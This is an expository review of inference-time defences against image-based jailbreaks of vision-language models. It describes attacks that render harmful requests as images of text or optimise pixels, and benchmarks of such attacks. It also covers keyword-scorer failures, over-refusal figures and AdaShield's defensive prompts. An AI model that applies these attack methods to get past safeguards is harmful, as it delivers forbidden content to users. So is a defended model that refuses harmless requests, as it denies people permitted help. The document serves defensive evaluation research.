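# Inference-time defences against jailbreaks of vision-language models

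## Jailbreaks through images and the points where a defence can act

A vision-language model (VLM) combines a language model with an image encoder to take images and text as input and answer in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Developers train the underlying language model to refuse requests for harmful content, such as instructions for a crime. A jailbreak is an input designed to obtain that content anyway. Images make this easy because a model that refuses a typed request will often comply when part of the request is in an image.

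An inference-time defence protects a model while it is in use, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Some add safety instructions to the input or screen it for attacks. Others correct the model's internal computation or its choice of words, or check the finished answer and rewrite it if necessary. The main alternative is to train the model further on examples of refusal.

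### Why refusals learned in text can fail with images

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. The encoder is usually a variant of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. A connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

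*Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts*, a survey by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), lists three common connector designs: a linear projection, a set of learnable queries that extract visual information, and cross-attention. The linear projection is the simplest to write down. The language model receives the sequence [W g(x), e(q)], where g(x) stands for the encoder's vectors for image x, W for the learned projection, and e(q) for the vectors of the typed question q. The image part, W g(x), need not match any word in the model's vocabulary.

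Developers usually start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests in text. They train the connector on image captions, then tune the connector and the language model on questions about images. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* that this visual training rarely includes safety examples, especially in models from academic groups. Any refusals the VLM makes therefore come from the chat model's earlier training on text.

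A test by Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-Protector*, shows how poorly they can carry over. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a given text. For an answer y of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, q, y_1 … y_{t−1}) ),

so a value of 1 means that the model gave every token full probability, and higher values mean less likely text. The researchers took questions from six harmful scenarios, prepared a harmless and a harmful answer to each, and compared the two. With text alone, the harmless answers were likelier, at an average perplexity of 1.24 against 1.93 for the harmful ones. With an image that combined a generated picture and a written key phrase, the order reversed: 1.99 for harmless answers and 1.60 for harmful ones. It reversed in all six scenarios. The harmless answers moved more than twice as far as the harmful ones, which suggests that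 the image mainly suppresses the refusal. Since the test scores prepared answers, it reveals a change in the model's leanings and gives no rate of harm.

Adding even a blank image to a harmful request can make a VLM more likely to answer it. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) put 200 harmful requests to six open VLMs, first as text alone and then with a blank image. The average attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack inputs that obtain a harmful answer, rose from 29.2% to 44.5% according to one automatic judge and from 22.6% to 39.9% according to another. However, both judges recorded a fall for one of the six models, Qwen-VL.

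Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, got a rather different result with LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that appears in most of this literature. When they paired a harmful question with an unrelated photograph, the model mostly refused, with an ASR of about 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. A photograph of the question's subject raised the rate sharply. They hypothesise that a relevant image activates the vision-language component, which had no safety training, while with an irrelevant image the response depends mainly on the language model. The blank-image result doesn't fit this hypothesis well, because a blank image is irrelevant to any question and yet it weakened LLaVA-1.5, among other models. The two groups used different questions and judges, which may account for some of the disagreement.

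There are at least three explanations of the underlying gap. Pi and colleagues compare images to a foreign language, because text models that learned to refuse in English do worse in other languages, and images are even further from the training data. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, put more weight on forgetting, in which visual training erodes the language model's refusals, and erodes them more when it updates more of the parameters. One experiment in the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues supports this view, since fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on LLaVA's instruction data degraded its safety. If images were only unfamiliar, the original refusals ought to have survived. Wang and colleagues think the refusals do survive but are overridden by a habit of compliance, because almost every example in visual training ends in a helpful answer.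 They restored much of the lost safety by training on harmless requests paired with plain refusals, without any harmful material, which is hard to explain if the model had forgotten what to refuse.

### Two families of attack

A structure-based attack puts the harmful meaning into the image as readable text or a recognisable picture. The typed question can then be innocuous, such as a request for help with whatever the image shows. These attacks need no access to the model's internals, and they exploit its ability to read, which developers want it to have.

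A perturbation-based attack optimises an image's pixels to make a harmful answer more probable. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an optimiser has far more freedom than it has with the discrete words of a text prompt. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, one group found that an image attack needed about a twelfth of the computation of the equivalent text attack. Some attacks use the target model's gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the output. Others optimise the image on a substitute model and then use it on the target, or estimate the target's gradients from repeated queries. One optimised image can sometimes work for many harmful requests.

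Four attack collections recur in tests of defences:

- FigStep renders harmful requests as images of text and pairs them with a harmless typed instruction; its question set, SafeBench, has 500 questions, 50 for each of ten topics.
- MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, each with three images (a generated picture, the key phrase as text, and both together), which makes 5,040 pairs.
- HADES pairs harmful requests with generated pictures, after refining the prompt to the image generator over several rounds.
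- JailBreakV tests whether jailbreak prompts written for text-only models also work on VLMs.

On MM-SafetyBench, images raised the average ASR against the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and almost all of the increase came from written words in the image. The average was 41.01% with text alone, 45.37% with a generated picture, 71.52% with the key phrase as an image of text, and 72.14% with both the picture and the phrase in the image. The text-only average is high partly because the benchmark includes requests for legal, financial and health advice, which the model answered readily without any image.

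JailBreakV points to a different weakness. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports its finding that text prompts able to break a language model are likely to break a VLM too, whatever image comes with them. A defence that examines only the image will therefore miss this older, simpler kind of attack.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

If the problem is a lack of safety examples in visual training, the obvious fix is to add them. Pi and colleagues tried this before building their own defence. They took harmful questions from a text dataset, kept the answers that annotators had marked harmless, made matching images, and fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on about 60,000 image-text pairs.

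Average ASR rose from 61.13% to 65.79% on the combined images and from 61.09% to 63.56% on images of text alone, although Pi and colleagues describe a marginal gain in safety. Success rates for malware requests fell, while those for pornography rose by more than twelve points on both kinds of image. Scores for ordinary ability also dropped, from 62.0% to 49.2% on GQA, a test of questions about real-world images, and from 30.5 to 19.5 on MM-Vet, a broader test of visual skills.

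Some researchers give three arguments for defending a VLM with a separate component instead of training it further. Images vary so much that no training set can cover all the harmful ones. A VLM is trained on far less visual data than language data, so further training easily damages its visual ability. Safety standards also differ between settings, since sexual advice may be proper in a medical service but improper in one for children, and an operator can swap a separate component to suit the setting.

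A counterargument is that Pi and colleagues used a poor training recipe. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, a curated set of 2,000 image-text safety examples, mixed with 5,000 ordinary ones. ASR fell from 96.37% to 0.18% on MM-SafetyBench and from 100% to 0% on FigStep. They scored answers by matching refusal phrases, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Pi and colleagues. Accuracy on ordinary image questions changed little, falling from 70.12% to 68.42% on the image questions in ScienceQA and rising from 55.10% to 56.36% on VizWizQA.

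The bill came in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of text questions for measuring this, the share of harmless questions that the model answered fell from 92.0% to 77.2%. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples it fell to 52.0%, and total ScienceQA accuracy dropped by about five points. The mixture evidently matters a good deal. The quality of the safety examples matters less than one might expect: when Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful images with random harmless ones, ASR on MM-SafetyBench stayed at 0.18%. (The swap did hurt one of their four models, whose ASR on FigStep rose to 38.4%.)

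Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to ruin a VLM, and the argument for leaving the weights alone has to rest on practical grounds. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) object that VLGuard requires the model's weights, which a company that rents a model through an interface may not have. *InferAligner* (2024) argues that training needs diverse safety data and considerable computation, while inference-time methods are simpler to apply. Standards also differ, and an operator can change a filter much more easily than a trained disposition. The two approaches can also be combined.

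Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *DACO* that safety prompts and answer classifiers, like fine-tuning, often fail against new patterns of attack, and that some of these methods may require running the query again. They are arguing for a rival approach, activation steering, which is also an inference-time defence.

### Four places to intervene

An undefended VLM is a function G that takes an image x and a question q and returns an answer y. It computes activations, the vectors of numbers at each layer and each position in the input, turns the last of them into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and repeats until the answer is complete. A defended system adds up to four operations:

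D(x, q) = O( x, q, G( I(x, q); A, C ) )

| Operation | What it acts on | What it may do | Access to the VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | the input | add instructions, alter the image, or refuse outright | none needed |
| A | the activations | add or subtract a vector, or remove a component | internal computation |
| C | the choice of words | raise or lower the probability of particular tokens | next-token probabilities |
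| O | the finished answer | pass it, replace it with a refusal, or rewrite it | the answer only |

If none of the four operations changes anything, D is the original model. If I refuses, the system returns the refusal and G never runs. The access column lists the minimum access required. A detector that reads the activations needs internal access as well, even if it acts at the input by blocking a request before the model generates anything.

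Other authors divide the process differently. Ye and colleagues distinguish input, internal and output defences, which groups A and C together. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024) uses four levels, including one for the image encoder and another for the rest of the model's computation. Separating A from C is useful because they need different access and can fail for different reasons. Correcting the activations works only if harmfulness corresponds to some usable direction in the model's internal space, whereas correcting word choice requires only a reason to prefer one next token over another.

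A 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues lists three methods under inference-time alignment. The first is a manually written system prompt that states what the model may and may not do (operation I). In Self-Moderation, the model reviews its own answer for leaked private information, revises it, checks whether it is sure, and repeats (operation O). InferAligner shifts the model's activations using vectors from a safety-aligned model, one trained to refuse harmful requests (operation A). The survey places a fourth method, MLLM-Protector, under training-time alignment because its harm detector and rewriting model both need training. But these are separate models that act on the finished answer and leave the VLM's weights unchanged, so a definition based on those weights would class MLLM-Protector as inference-time too.

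None of the four acts on the choice of words, but more recent work does. *SafeSteer*, for instance, intervenes there because, according to the paper, VLMs can tell harmful from harmless inputs while they generate, even though attacks through images are harder to spot.

### Four hard cases

Average success rates can hide what a defence actually responds to. Four kinds of input, labelled A to D, help to expose it.

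In case A, the harmful text is in an image. A user uploads a picture of a written request for help with a crime and types only, "Please complete the list." A filter that checks only the typed words would miss the request, but one that also runs text recognition on the image can easily detect it. Xu and colleagues consider text recognition an effective detector for attacks of this kind.

Case B is a perturbed image. It looks like an ordinary photograph, for example of a panda, but an attacker has optimised its pixels, and the harmful request is in the typed question. Xu and colleagues note that text recognition fails here because the image contains no text. A check of the typed question might succeed, since the request is stated openly there. But many defences rely on the model's own refusal, which the perturbation has weakened.

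Case C is a harmless image that contains alarming words. Someone photographs a museum label about the history of a bomb, or a poster that warns of drug overdoses, and asks for a translation. The model should translate it. A defence that reacts to the words *bomb* and *overdose* will refuse, but the same reaction scores well on a benchmark made up entirely of attacks. Case C is the visual counterpart of the XSTest questions on which fine-tuned LLaVA lost nearly fifteen points.

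In case D, the image and the question are harmful only together. "How do I clean this so that no trace is left?" is harmless when asked about a wine stain on a carpet. A photograph of a bloodstained knife might come from a film set, and describing it does no harm. Together, they may be a request for help destroying evidence. A defence that scores the image and the text separately, then adds the scores, can let both through.

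The standard attack collections give little evidence about case D. MM-SafetyBench comes closest, because its reworded questions refer to "this product" and the image shows which product is meant. But in the versions whose images contain writing, any text reader can find the harmful phrase, so they belong to case A. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* treats "fused safety risks" as a threat that safety frameworks designed for a single kind of input do not capture.

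## What counts as a successful defence

A defence can fail by letting harmful answers through or by blocking harmless ones, and a single percentage rarely shows both. Papers on VLM defences report some combination of four measures.

The commonest is the attack success rate. For n attack inputs, with requests q_1 … q_n and answers r_1 … r_n,

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(q_i, r_i),

where J, the judge, returns 1 if it decides that the attack obtained a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The refusal rate is the share of answers in some stated set that decline the request, and over-refusal is the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests. Retained usefulness is the model's score on ordinary visual tasks with the defence switched on, compared with its score without it. Researchers often take these tasks from MM-Vet, whose open questions a language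 model grades, from MMBench, which is multiple choice, or from GQA, which expects a short answer.

A system that replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, the best possible. But its over-refusal rate is 100%, and it scores roughly zero on MM-Vet, MMBench and GQA. It would look like a perfect defence if judged by ASR alone. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures refusals of harmful and harmless queries together, which exposes such a system.

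The attack success rate (ASR) and the refusal rate on attacks needn't add up to 100%, because an answer can be off-topic, garbled or empty. Such an answer isn't a refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker either, so counting every non-refusal as a successful attack overstates the ASR.

Measured over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless requests the test includes. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of defences for text models, counts partial refusals as well as full ones. It found consistently more over-refusal on XSTest, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones, than on prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary conversations. The same defence could also behave very differently on different models. For images, *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tests harmless instructions paired with a harmful picture, which is similar to case C. Usefulness scores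 can't replace such a test. A defence that refuses to translate a museum label about a bomb could still do well on GQA, because few GQA questions would trigger a refusal.

### Phrases, model judges and people

Keyword matching needs fewer resources than any other way of scoring an answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes an early form in which an attack counted as successful if the answer didn't begin with a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. Anyone can rerun such a rule and get the same result, but it doesn't check whether the rest of the answer helps the attacker.

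Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, exploited this with a sham defence that told three VLMs to answer each question and then add "I'm sorry". ASR on FigStep fell almost to zero, although the instruction gave the models no reason to withhold anything. On MM-Vet, which contains only harmless questions, the measured abstention rate rose from zero to nearly 100%, but the accuracy of the strongest model, InternVL2, fell only slightly, so it was still answering the questions.

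A scorer that looks for standard refusal phrases can also count a refusal as a successful attack. When Guo and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-14B to screen requests from VLGuard, adding image captions raised the measured attack success rate (ASR) on one part of the set from 11.1% to 79.9%. They read the answers and found that Qwen2.5 often declined harmful requests without using any of the standard phrases, so an unknown part of that rise was scoring error.

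The sham defence also casts some doubt on another of Guo and colleagues' findings. They report that VLMs protected by fine-tuning or by AdaShield, a defence that adds safety instructions, often refuse to caption harmless images. If they counted those refusals the way they did on MM-Vet, some may have been useful captions with a cautious sentence attached.

Model judges read the whole answer. Some are general language models with a grading prompt. Others are guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe; Meta's Llama Guard is the usual choice. Guo and colleagues compared Llama Guard with keyword matching on VLM answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most values were negative or close to zero, so a defence can look strong by one method and weak by the other.

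Mu compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of answers from text models. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 answers in the first set and wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. On the second set, which had no outright refusals, a simpler judge from JailbreakBench reached 85.5% accuracy, but its precision was only 64.7%, so more than a third of the attacks it marked as successful had failed. Accuracy makes a judge look better than it is on this set because only 73 of the 330 answers were successful attacks. Marking every attack as failed would have been right 78% of the time.

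Human judgement is the reference for these evaluations, but it is slow and expensive to obtain. FigStep used manual checks of answers, as Liu and colleagues recount in their 2024 survey, before the field moved towards cheaper methods. Human annotators also disagree. The three who labelled Mu's first set reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so some apparent errors by automated judges may be due to doubtful human labels.

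A sensible compromise is to have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters reviewed answers that Llama Guard 3 had scored. The judge matched their consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five errors were safe answers it had called compliant, so it overstated attack success. Another judge, ShieldGemma, missed ten answers that the raters considered compliant. *MultiBreak* (2026), which covers attacks spread over several turns of conversation, also found that Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers. A GPT judge flagged far fewer of them but agreed less well with people overall. Checking a judge on one kind of attack evidently doesn't show how well it will do on another.

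Even a judge with a known accuracy can distort a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this with a short formula. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Then

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose that half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and that the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the rest, the measured ASR is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, the measured ASR is 60%. The second system then looks 14 points worse, even though the two are equally safe.

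The formula matters for defences because a defence changes how a model writes, which may change the judge's error rates. In the extreme case, the "I'm sorry" instruction pushes a keyword scorer's TPR close to zero, so the measured ASR falls too, whatever the value of α.

### An audit that overturned its own result

*Auditing Inference-Time Defense Evaluation for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a failure. It re-examines the team's own experiments, in which they ran eight open VLMs from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families with simplified copies of three published defences. The AdaShield copy was a fixed instruction to consider possible harm and refuse if necessary. The RapGuard copy prompted the model to reason through three safety questions before responding. The SmoothVLM copy added random noise to the image five times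 and took a majority vote over the five results.

Because of the audit, they stopped interpreting the keyword scores on harmless questions as a sign of mass refusal, which would have made the defences almost useless in practice.

The problem was the scorer's list of 15 refusal markers, which included both phrases such as "I cannot" and "I refuse" and the single words "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical". A model that has just been told to check for harm tends to write about harm, and the scorer recorded a refusal if any of these words appeared anywhere in the answer.

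In case C, the photographed museum label, the model might reply, "I checked the image for harmful or unsafe instructions and found none. The label says that this bomb casing dates from 1943." This reply gives the user the translation. The table shows each method's verdict on this reply and on two replies to an attack. The narrow list comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). It has twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and none of the three bare words. The entries for the guard model, the model judge and the human reviewer show the verdicts they would give if they made no mistakes.

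| Scorer | Safety check, then the translation | Same safety check, then instructions for a crime | Change of subject without an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad phrase list | refusal | refusal | no refusal |
| Narrow phrase list | no refusal | no refusal | no refusal |
| Guard model | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Model judge asked about refusal | answer | answer | refusal |
| Human reviewer | answer, and can check the translation | harmful answer | refusal |

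The broad list fails on all three. It inflates over-refusal in the first column and hides a successful attack in the second, so it can make a defensive prompt look both safer and more obstructive than it is. The narrow list gets the translation right but misses a polite evasion. A guard model measures safety rather than refusal, since a refusal and a harmless answer both count as "safe". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* therefore reports a refusal score and a separate safety score from Llama Guard 2.

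Nutfullin and colleagues rescored answers to 500 harmless questions drawn from MMBench. Eight models in seven configurations gave 28,000 answers, of which the keyword scorer had flagged 7,532, or 27%. A judge from Anthropic's Haiku family of models labelled each answer it received as a refusal, an answer or garbage. It received every flagged answer, apart from a few that the system itself had refused, and a 10% sample of those without a flag. The estimate for each model and configuration was

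refusals = R_D + R_C + (f / n_s) · A,

where R_D is the number of direct refusals by the system, R_C the number that the judge found among flagged answers, f the number it found in a sample of n_s unflagged answers, and A the total number of unflagged answers.

The total came to about 138 refusals, or 0.52% of all usable answers, and the keyword count was 54.6 times too high. Most of the false alarms were answers that repeated defensive language, and 90.1% of them came from configurations with the RapGuard copy. Its prompt led models to open 20 to 78% of their answers with a safety preamble, depending on the model. A preamble is a nuisance for users but not a refusal. The scorer also missed 27 of the 31 direct refusals because they contained none of its markers.

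The keyword scorer did poorly on attacks too. Nutfullin and colleagues compared it with the judge on 246 answers. The scorer labelled 72 of them harmful, but the judge labelled only 30 of those 72 harmful. The scorer also labelled 13 answers harmless that the judge labelled harmful. The answers weren't chosen at random, so these counts show that the scorer makes both kinds of error, but not how often it usually makes them.

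### Three tests of evidence

Nutfullin and colleagues propose three checks before anyone interprets a defence's score, and their own archive failed all of them.

A defence counts as successful only if the intended input reached the model. Nutfullin and colleagues discarded three of their seven attack sets, 4,180 of 9,000 inputs, because they failed this requirement. For MM-SafetyBench, the code had drawn the reworded question into the images instead of the harmful key phrase. In the image version of JailBreakV, only 360 of 2,000 entries had an image, and the program could send the rest as text alone without warning. The third set was supposed to contain optimised adversarial patches but had text and a random rectangle. A better judge could not repair these results, because the models never received the stated attack.

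The archive must also contain the answer that the user would have seen. For the noise-based defence, the program recorded a majority vote over five keyword verdicts instead of a readable answer. Empty answers counted as safe because they matched neither the list of refusal markers nor the list of harmful markers. Only totals remain for the four surviving attack sets, so how often this happened cannot be determined.

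Finally, the scorer has to measure what the study claims to measure. A safety word, a harmless answer and a refusal are different things, but the original analysis treated one as evidence of another. The same caution applies to results that look bad for a defence. With the two safety prompts combined, one InternVL model's keyword safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful text requests, fell from 97.5% to 85.0%. Nutfullin and colleagues want the test repeated with a better judge before anyone concludes that the prompts made the model less safe.

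The corrected refusal figure also has weaknesses. In 580 cases the judge labelled the same answer twice, and its labels matched 95.3% of the time, but nearly all of those answers were plainly not refusals. In a subset of 420 pairs from one model, agreement on which answers were refusals was only 16%. Sampling adds more noise. Where the judge labelled 50 unflagged answers out of 500, each refusal among them counts as ten, or two percentage points. The highest estimate for any model and configuration, 3.24%, drops to 0.4% if duplicate labels that disagree are resolved differently. The judge was also given each answer without its question, and no second model or person checked its labels.

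So the estimate of 138 refusals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It is much more certain that the original claim is wrong. The judge checked practically all the flagged answers, and it would need to have misclassified thousands of refusals as answers for there to have been anything like mass refusal. If the true number of refusals were three times the estimate, the keyword count would still be about 18 times too high.

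However, the audit doesn't show that the published defences preserve usefulness. It tested copies that used fixed text, whereas AdaShield adapts its prompt and RapGuard generates a rationale for each input. Nutfullin and colleagues also didn't obtain a usefulness score, because their MMBench prompts had left out the answer options, and a low refusal rate doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

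### Questions to put to any figure

The number of attempts can also shift an ASR while the model and the defence stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack was scored on a single answer per request and its rival on 392. A defence that blocks 99% of independent attempts would still fail at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The researchers also obtained an ASR of 83% from Llama 2 7B by sending unaltered harmful requests 50 times each, with the model set to produce highly random output.

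Evaluators must also choose which requests to count as harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A defence tested on such a set gets credit for refusing questions that it should answer.

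A reader can put these questions to any figure in the literature:

- What did the judge look for: refusal phrases, harmful content, or real help with the request?
- Did people check the judge on answers from this model with this defence in place?
- How many attempts did the attacker get, and did one success count as a win?
- Were the requests harmful enough that a refusal was the right response?
- Which harmless requests did the researchers use to measure over-refusal, and did any of them look alarming?
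- What happened to the accuracy of ordinary answers?
- How much computation did the defence add? *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research on text models, counts overhead alongside safety and usefulness, and the noise-based copy in the audit took 5 to 13 times as long to process a batch.
- Did the researchers run the published defence or a simplified copy?
- Could someone else inspect the images that went in and the answers that came out?

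## Safety instructions added to the prompt

The easiest way to modify the input is to add a defensive prompt, which is text that tells the model to check for harm and refuse if it finds any. The VLM then answers (x, d + q) instead of (x, q), where d is the added text. An operator can use the same d for every input or choose it to suit the image and the question.

Since a defensive prompt gives the model no new abilities, it works only if three premises hold:

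- Perception: the model can see or read the harmful material.
- Recognition: the model can tell that the material is harmful in its context.
- Obedience: the model follows the safety instruction even when the attacker's input pulls the other way.

In case A, where the request is written in an image, the model can almost certainly read the request, because it couldn't carry it out otherwise. It will probably also recognise the request as harmful, since it would often refuse the same words if they were typed. Whether it will obey the safety instruction is less certain, but the prompt "Please complete the list" at least doesn't contradict that instruction.

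Some attacks pair a typed harmful request with a perturbed image. The model can read the request and probably recognise it as harmful, but the image is optimised to make the model comply anyway. If the attacker optimised the image without the operator's safety instruction in the input, adding that instruction may weaken the attack. An attacker who knows the instruction can include it in the optimisation.

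In Case C, the museum label about a bomb, the model must instead recognise that alarming words are harmless, and an instruction to look for anything suspicious makes that harder. In Case D, the model must connect a knife in a photograph with a question about cleaning. An instruction can prompt the model to make that inference, but the model must still be able to make it.

### Hand-written prompts

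Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on LLaVA-1.5 in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*. They asked the model to name real people in photographs and counted any real name, right or wrong, as a successful attack. Then they replaced the default system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, with a safety version.

The 13-billion-parameter model mostly followed the instruction. In a version with weights compressed to 8 bits each, the safety prompt cut the share of answers that gave a name from 67.1% to 8.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model's share fell only from 76.5% to 63.5%, and it never refused outright. When the input also made this smaller model recall its system prompt, it refused 85.9% of the time, compared with 6.5% when the same reminder was used with the default prompt. So the smaller model was able to follow the instruction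 but usually didn't without the reminder. The reminder didn't always help, though. In a 4-bit version of the larger model with the safety prompt, it raised the naming rate from 4.1% to 17.0%.

The best-known defensive prompt comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShield*. Their fixed version, AdaShield-S, has four parts:

1. The model must "examine the image carefully for any text or items" that suggest harmful activity.
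2. It must then consider the image and the typed instruction together, which makes the check a short chain of reasoning.
3. If it finds the content unethical, illegal or dangerous, it must answer "I am sorry".
4. Otherwise it should carry out the user's instruction safely and correctly. (The prompt actually has "Instead" where the sense requires "otherwise".)

Wang and colleagues tested variants of this prompt on CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the best wording evidently depends on the model. On MM-SafetyBench, CogVLM had an ASR of 52.0% with a prompt that asked it to check only the instruction, compared with 16.1% with the full prompt. A prompt that asked only for the image check did better than the full prompt on LLaVA, where it cut the FigStep ASR to 0.2%, compared with 26.1% for the full prompt, but it did much worse on CogVLM.

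Removing the prescribed "I am sorry" from the prompt had the largest effect, raising CogVLM's ASR on FigStep from zero to 80.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a prompt must specify how to refuse. But they scored these answers by checking for refusal phrases, so part of the rise may come from refusals that were worded differently.

The last part of the prompt helps keep the models useful. Without it, CogVLM's score on MM-Vet dropped from 45.9 to 14.3 and LLaVA's from 35.2 to 29.8.

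### AdaShield-A: a stored pool of prompts

AdaShield-S does less well on requests for legal, financial or health advice, which the benchmarks treat as forbidden. A general warning about danger doesn't tell the model that these are off limits. The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, adds specific rules. It prepares them in advance from a few attack examples:

1. The target VLM answers a known attack with the current defensive prompt in place. If it refuses, the prompt goes straight to step 5.
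2. If it complies, a second language model, the defender, receives the failed prompt and the harmful answer. It also has the name of the forbidden topic and the rule for it. It writes a new prompt and gives a reason for the change. Wang and colleagues used Vicuna-13B.
3. The target answers again with the new prompt, and a phrase list decides whether it refused.
4. If it didn't, the defender tries again with the new failure as feedback.
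5. The system tests a successful prompt on a small validation set and keeps it if its ASR there is below 80%, which is a lenient bar. GPT-4 then rephrases the surviving prompts for variety, and the rephrasings that still work go into a pool, each stored with the attack that produced it.

The preparation used 50 FigStep attacks and 156 from MM-SafetyBench, with 20 and 76 more for validation.

When a user sends an input, CLIP converts its text and image into vectors t and v. The system compares these with the vectors t_i and v_i of each stored attack. Since it normalises the vectors before joining them, the similarity is simply the average of two cosines:

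s_i = ½ [cos(t, t_i) + cos(v, v_i)].

The system finds the stored attack with the highest s_i and, if s_i exceeds 0.7, adds the safety prompt stored with it to the input. Otherwise it treats the input as harmless and adds nothing. FigStep attacks all use the same typed instruction, so a new one matches the stored text exactly, and its image cosine only has to exceed 0.4 to trigger the defence.

The table gives results for both versions. Each pair of ASR figures comes from a phrase list and then from a GPT judge.

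| VLM | Defence | ASR on MM-SafetyBench (%) | ASR on FigStep (%) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 75.8 / 67.7 | 70.5 / 87.2 | 36.8 |
| | AdaShield-S | 24.4 / 20.6 | 26.1 / 35.6 | 35.2 |
| | AdaShield-A | 15.2 / 15.4 | 10.5 / 22.3 | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | none | 83.6 / 71.8 | 85.2 / 62.7 | 50.0 |
| | AdaShield-S | 16.1 / 9.1 | 0 / 0 | 45.9 |
| | AdaShield-A | 1.4 / 1.4 | 0 / 0 | 51.0 |
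| MiniGPT-v2 | none | 65.8 / 23.9 | 95.7 / 3.3 | 14.8 |
| | AdaShield-S | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.4 |
| | AdaShield-A | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13.9 |

The fixed prompt reduced MiniGPT-v2's ASR to 0% but made the model nearly useless, as the last column shows. The fall from 95.7% on FigStep also greatly overstates the safety gain, because the GPT judge rated only 3.3% of the undefended answers as harmful. Both scorers showed large reductions for LLaVA and CogVLM, so the improvement in those models is real.

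The model stays useful largely because of the threshold. Most MM-Vet inputs are very different from the stored attacks, so they get no added text. Raising the threshold improved the MM-Vet score but also raised the ASR. Matching the prompt to the input had a modest effect. When Wang and colleagues drew a prompt at random from the pool, LLaVA's ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 18.2% instead of 15.2%, still better than with the fixed prompt. The pool is also less effective on a model it wasn't prepared for. With prompts prepared for CogVLM, LLaVA's ASR was 22.3%, close to the 24.4% achieved with the fixed prompt, which requires no preparation.

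Preparation on common crimes alone left an ASR of 27.4% on the professional and political topics. Preparation on the professional and political topics alone left lower ASRs, 18.9% on those topics and 10.9% on common crimes. Some of the prompts behind these figures are crude. One instructs the model to refuse any financial activity and cites "the safety rules of scenario 11", a benchmark label that is meaningless to the model. An operator who wants a VLM to explain a bank statement would have to remove such prompts.

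The retrieval step adds almost no time. LLaVA took 1.82 seconds on average to respond to harmless questions, compared with 1.76 without a defence. Its response time for harmful questions fell from 9.40 seconds to 1.46 because refusals are short.

AdaShield was built for case A, though Wang and colleagues say that it doesn't cover perturbation-based attacks. In case D, a picture of a knife with a question about cleaning may not resemble any stored attack, and the model then gets no warning. In case C, the result depends largely on the format. A photographed museum label might fall below the similarity threshold, but a harmless list typed out as an image in the style of FigStep could easily exceed it.

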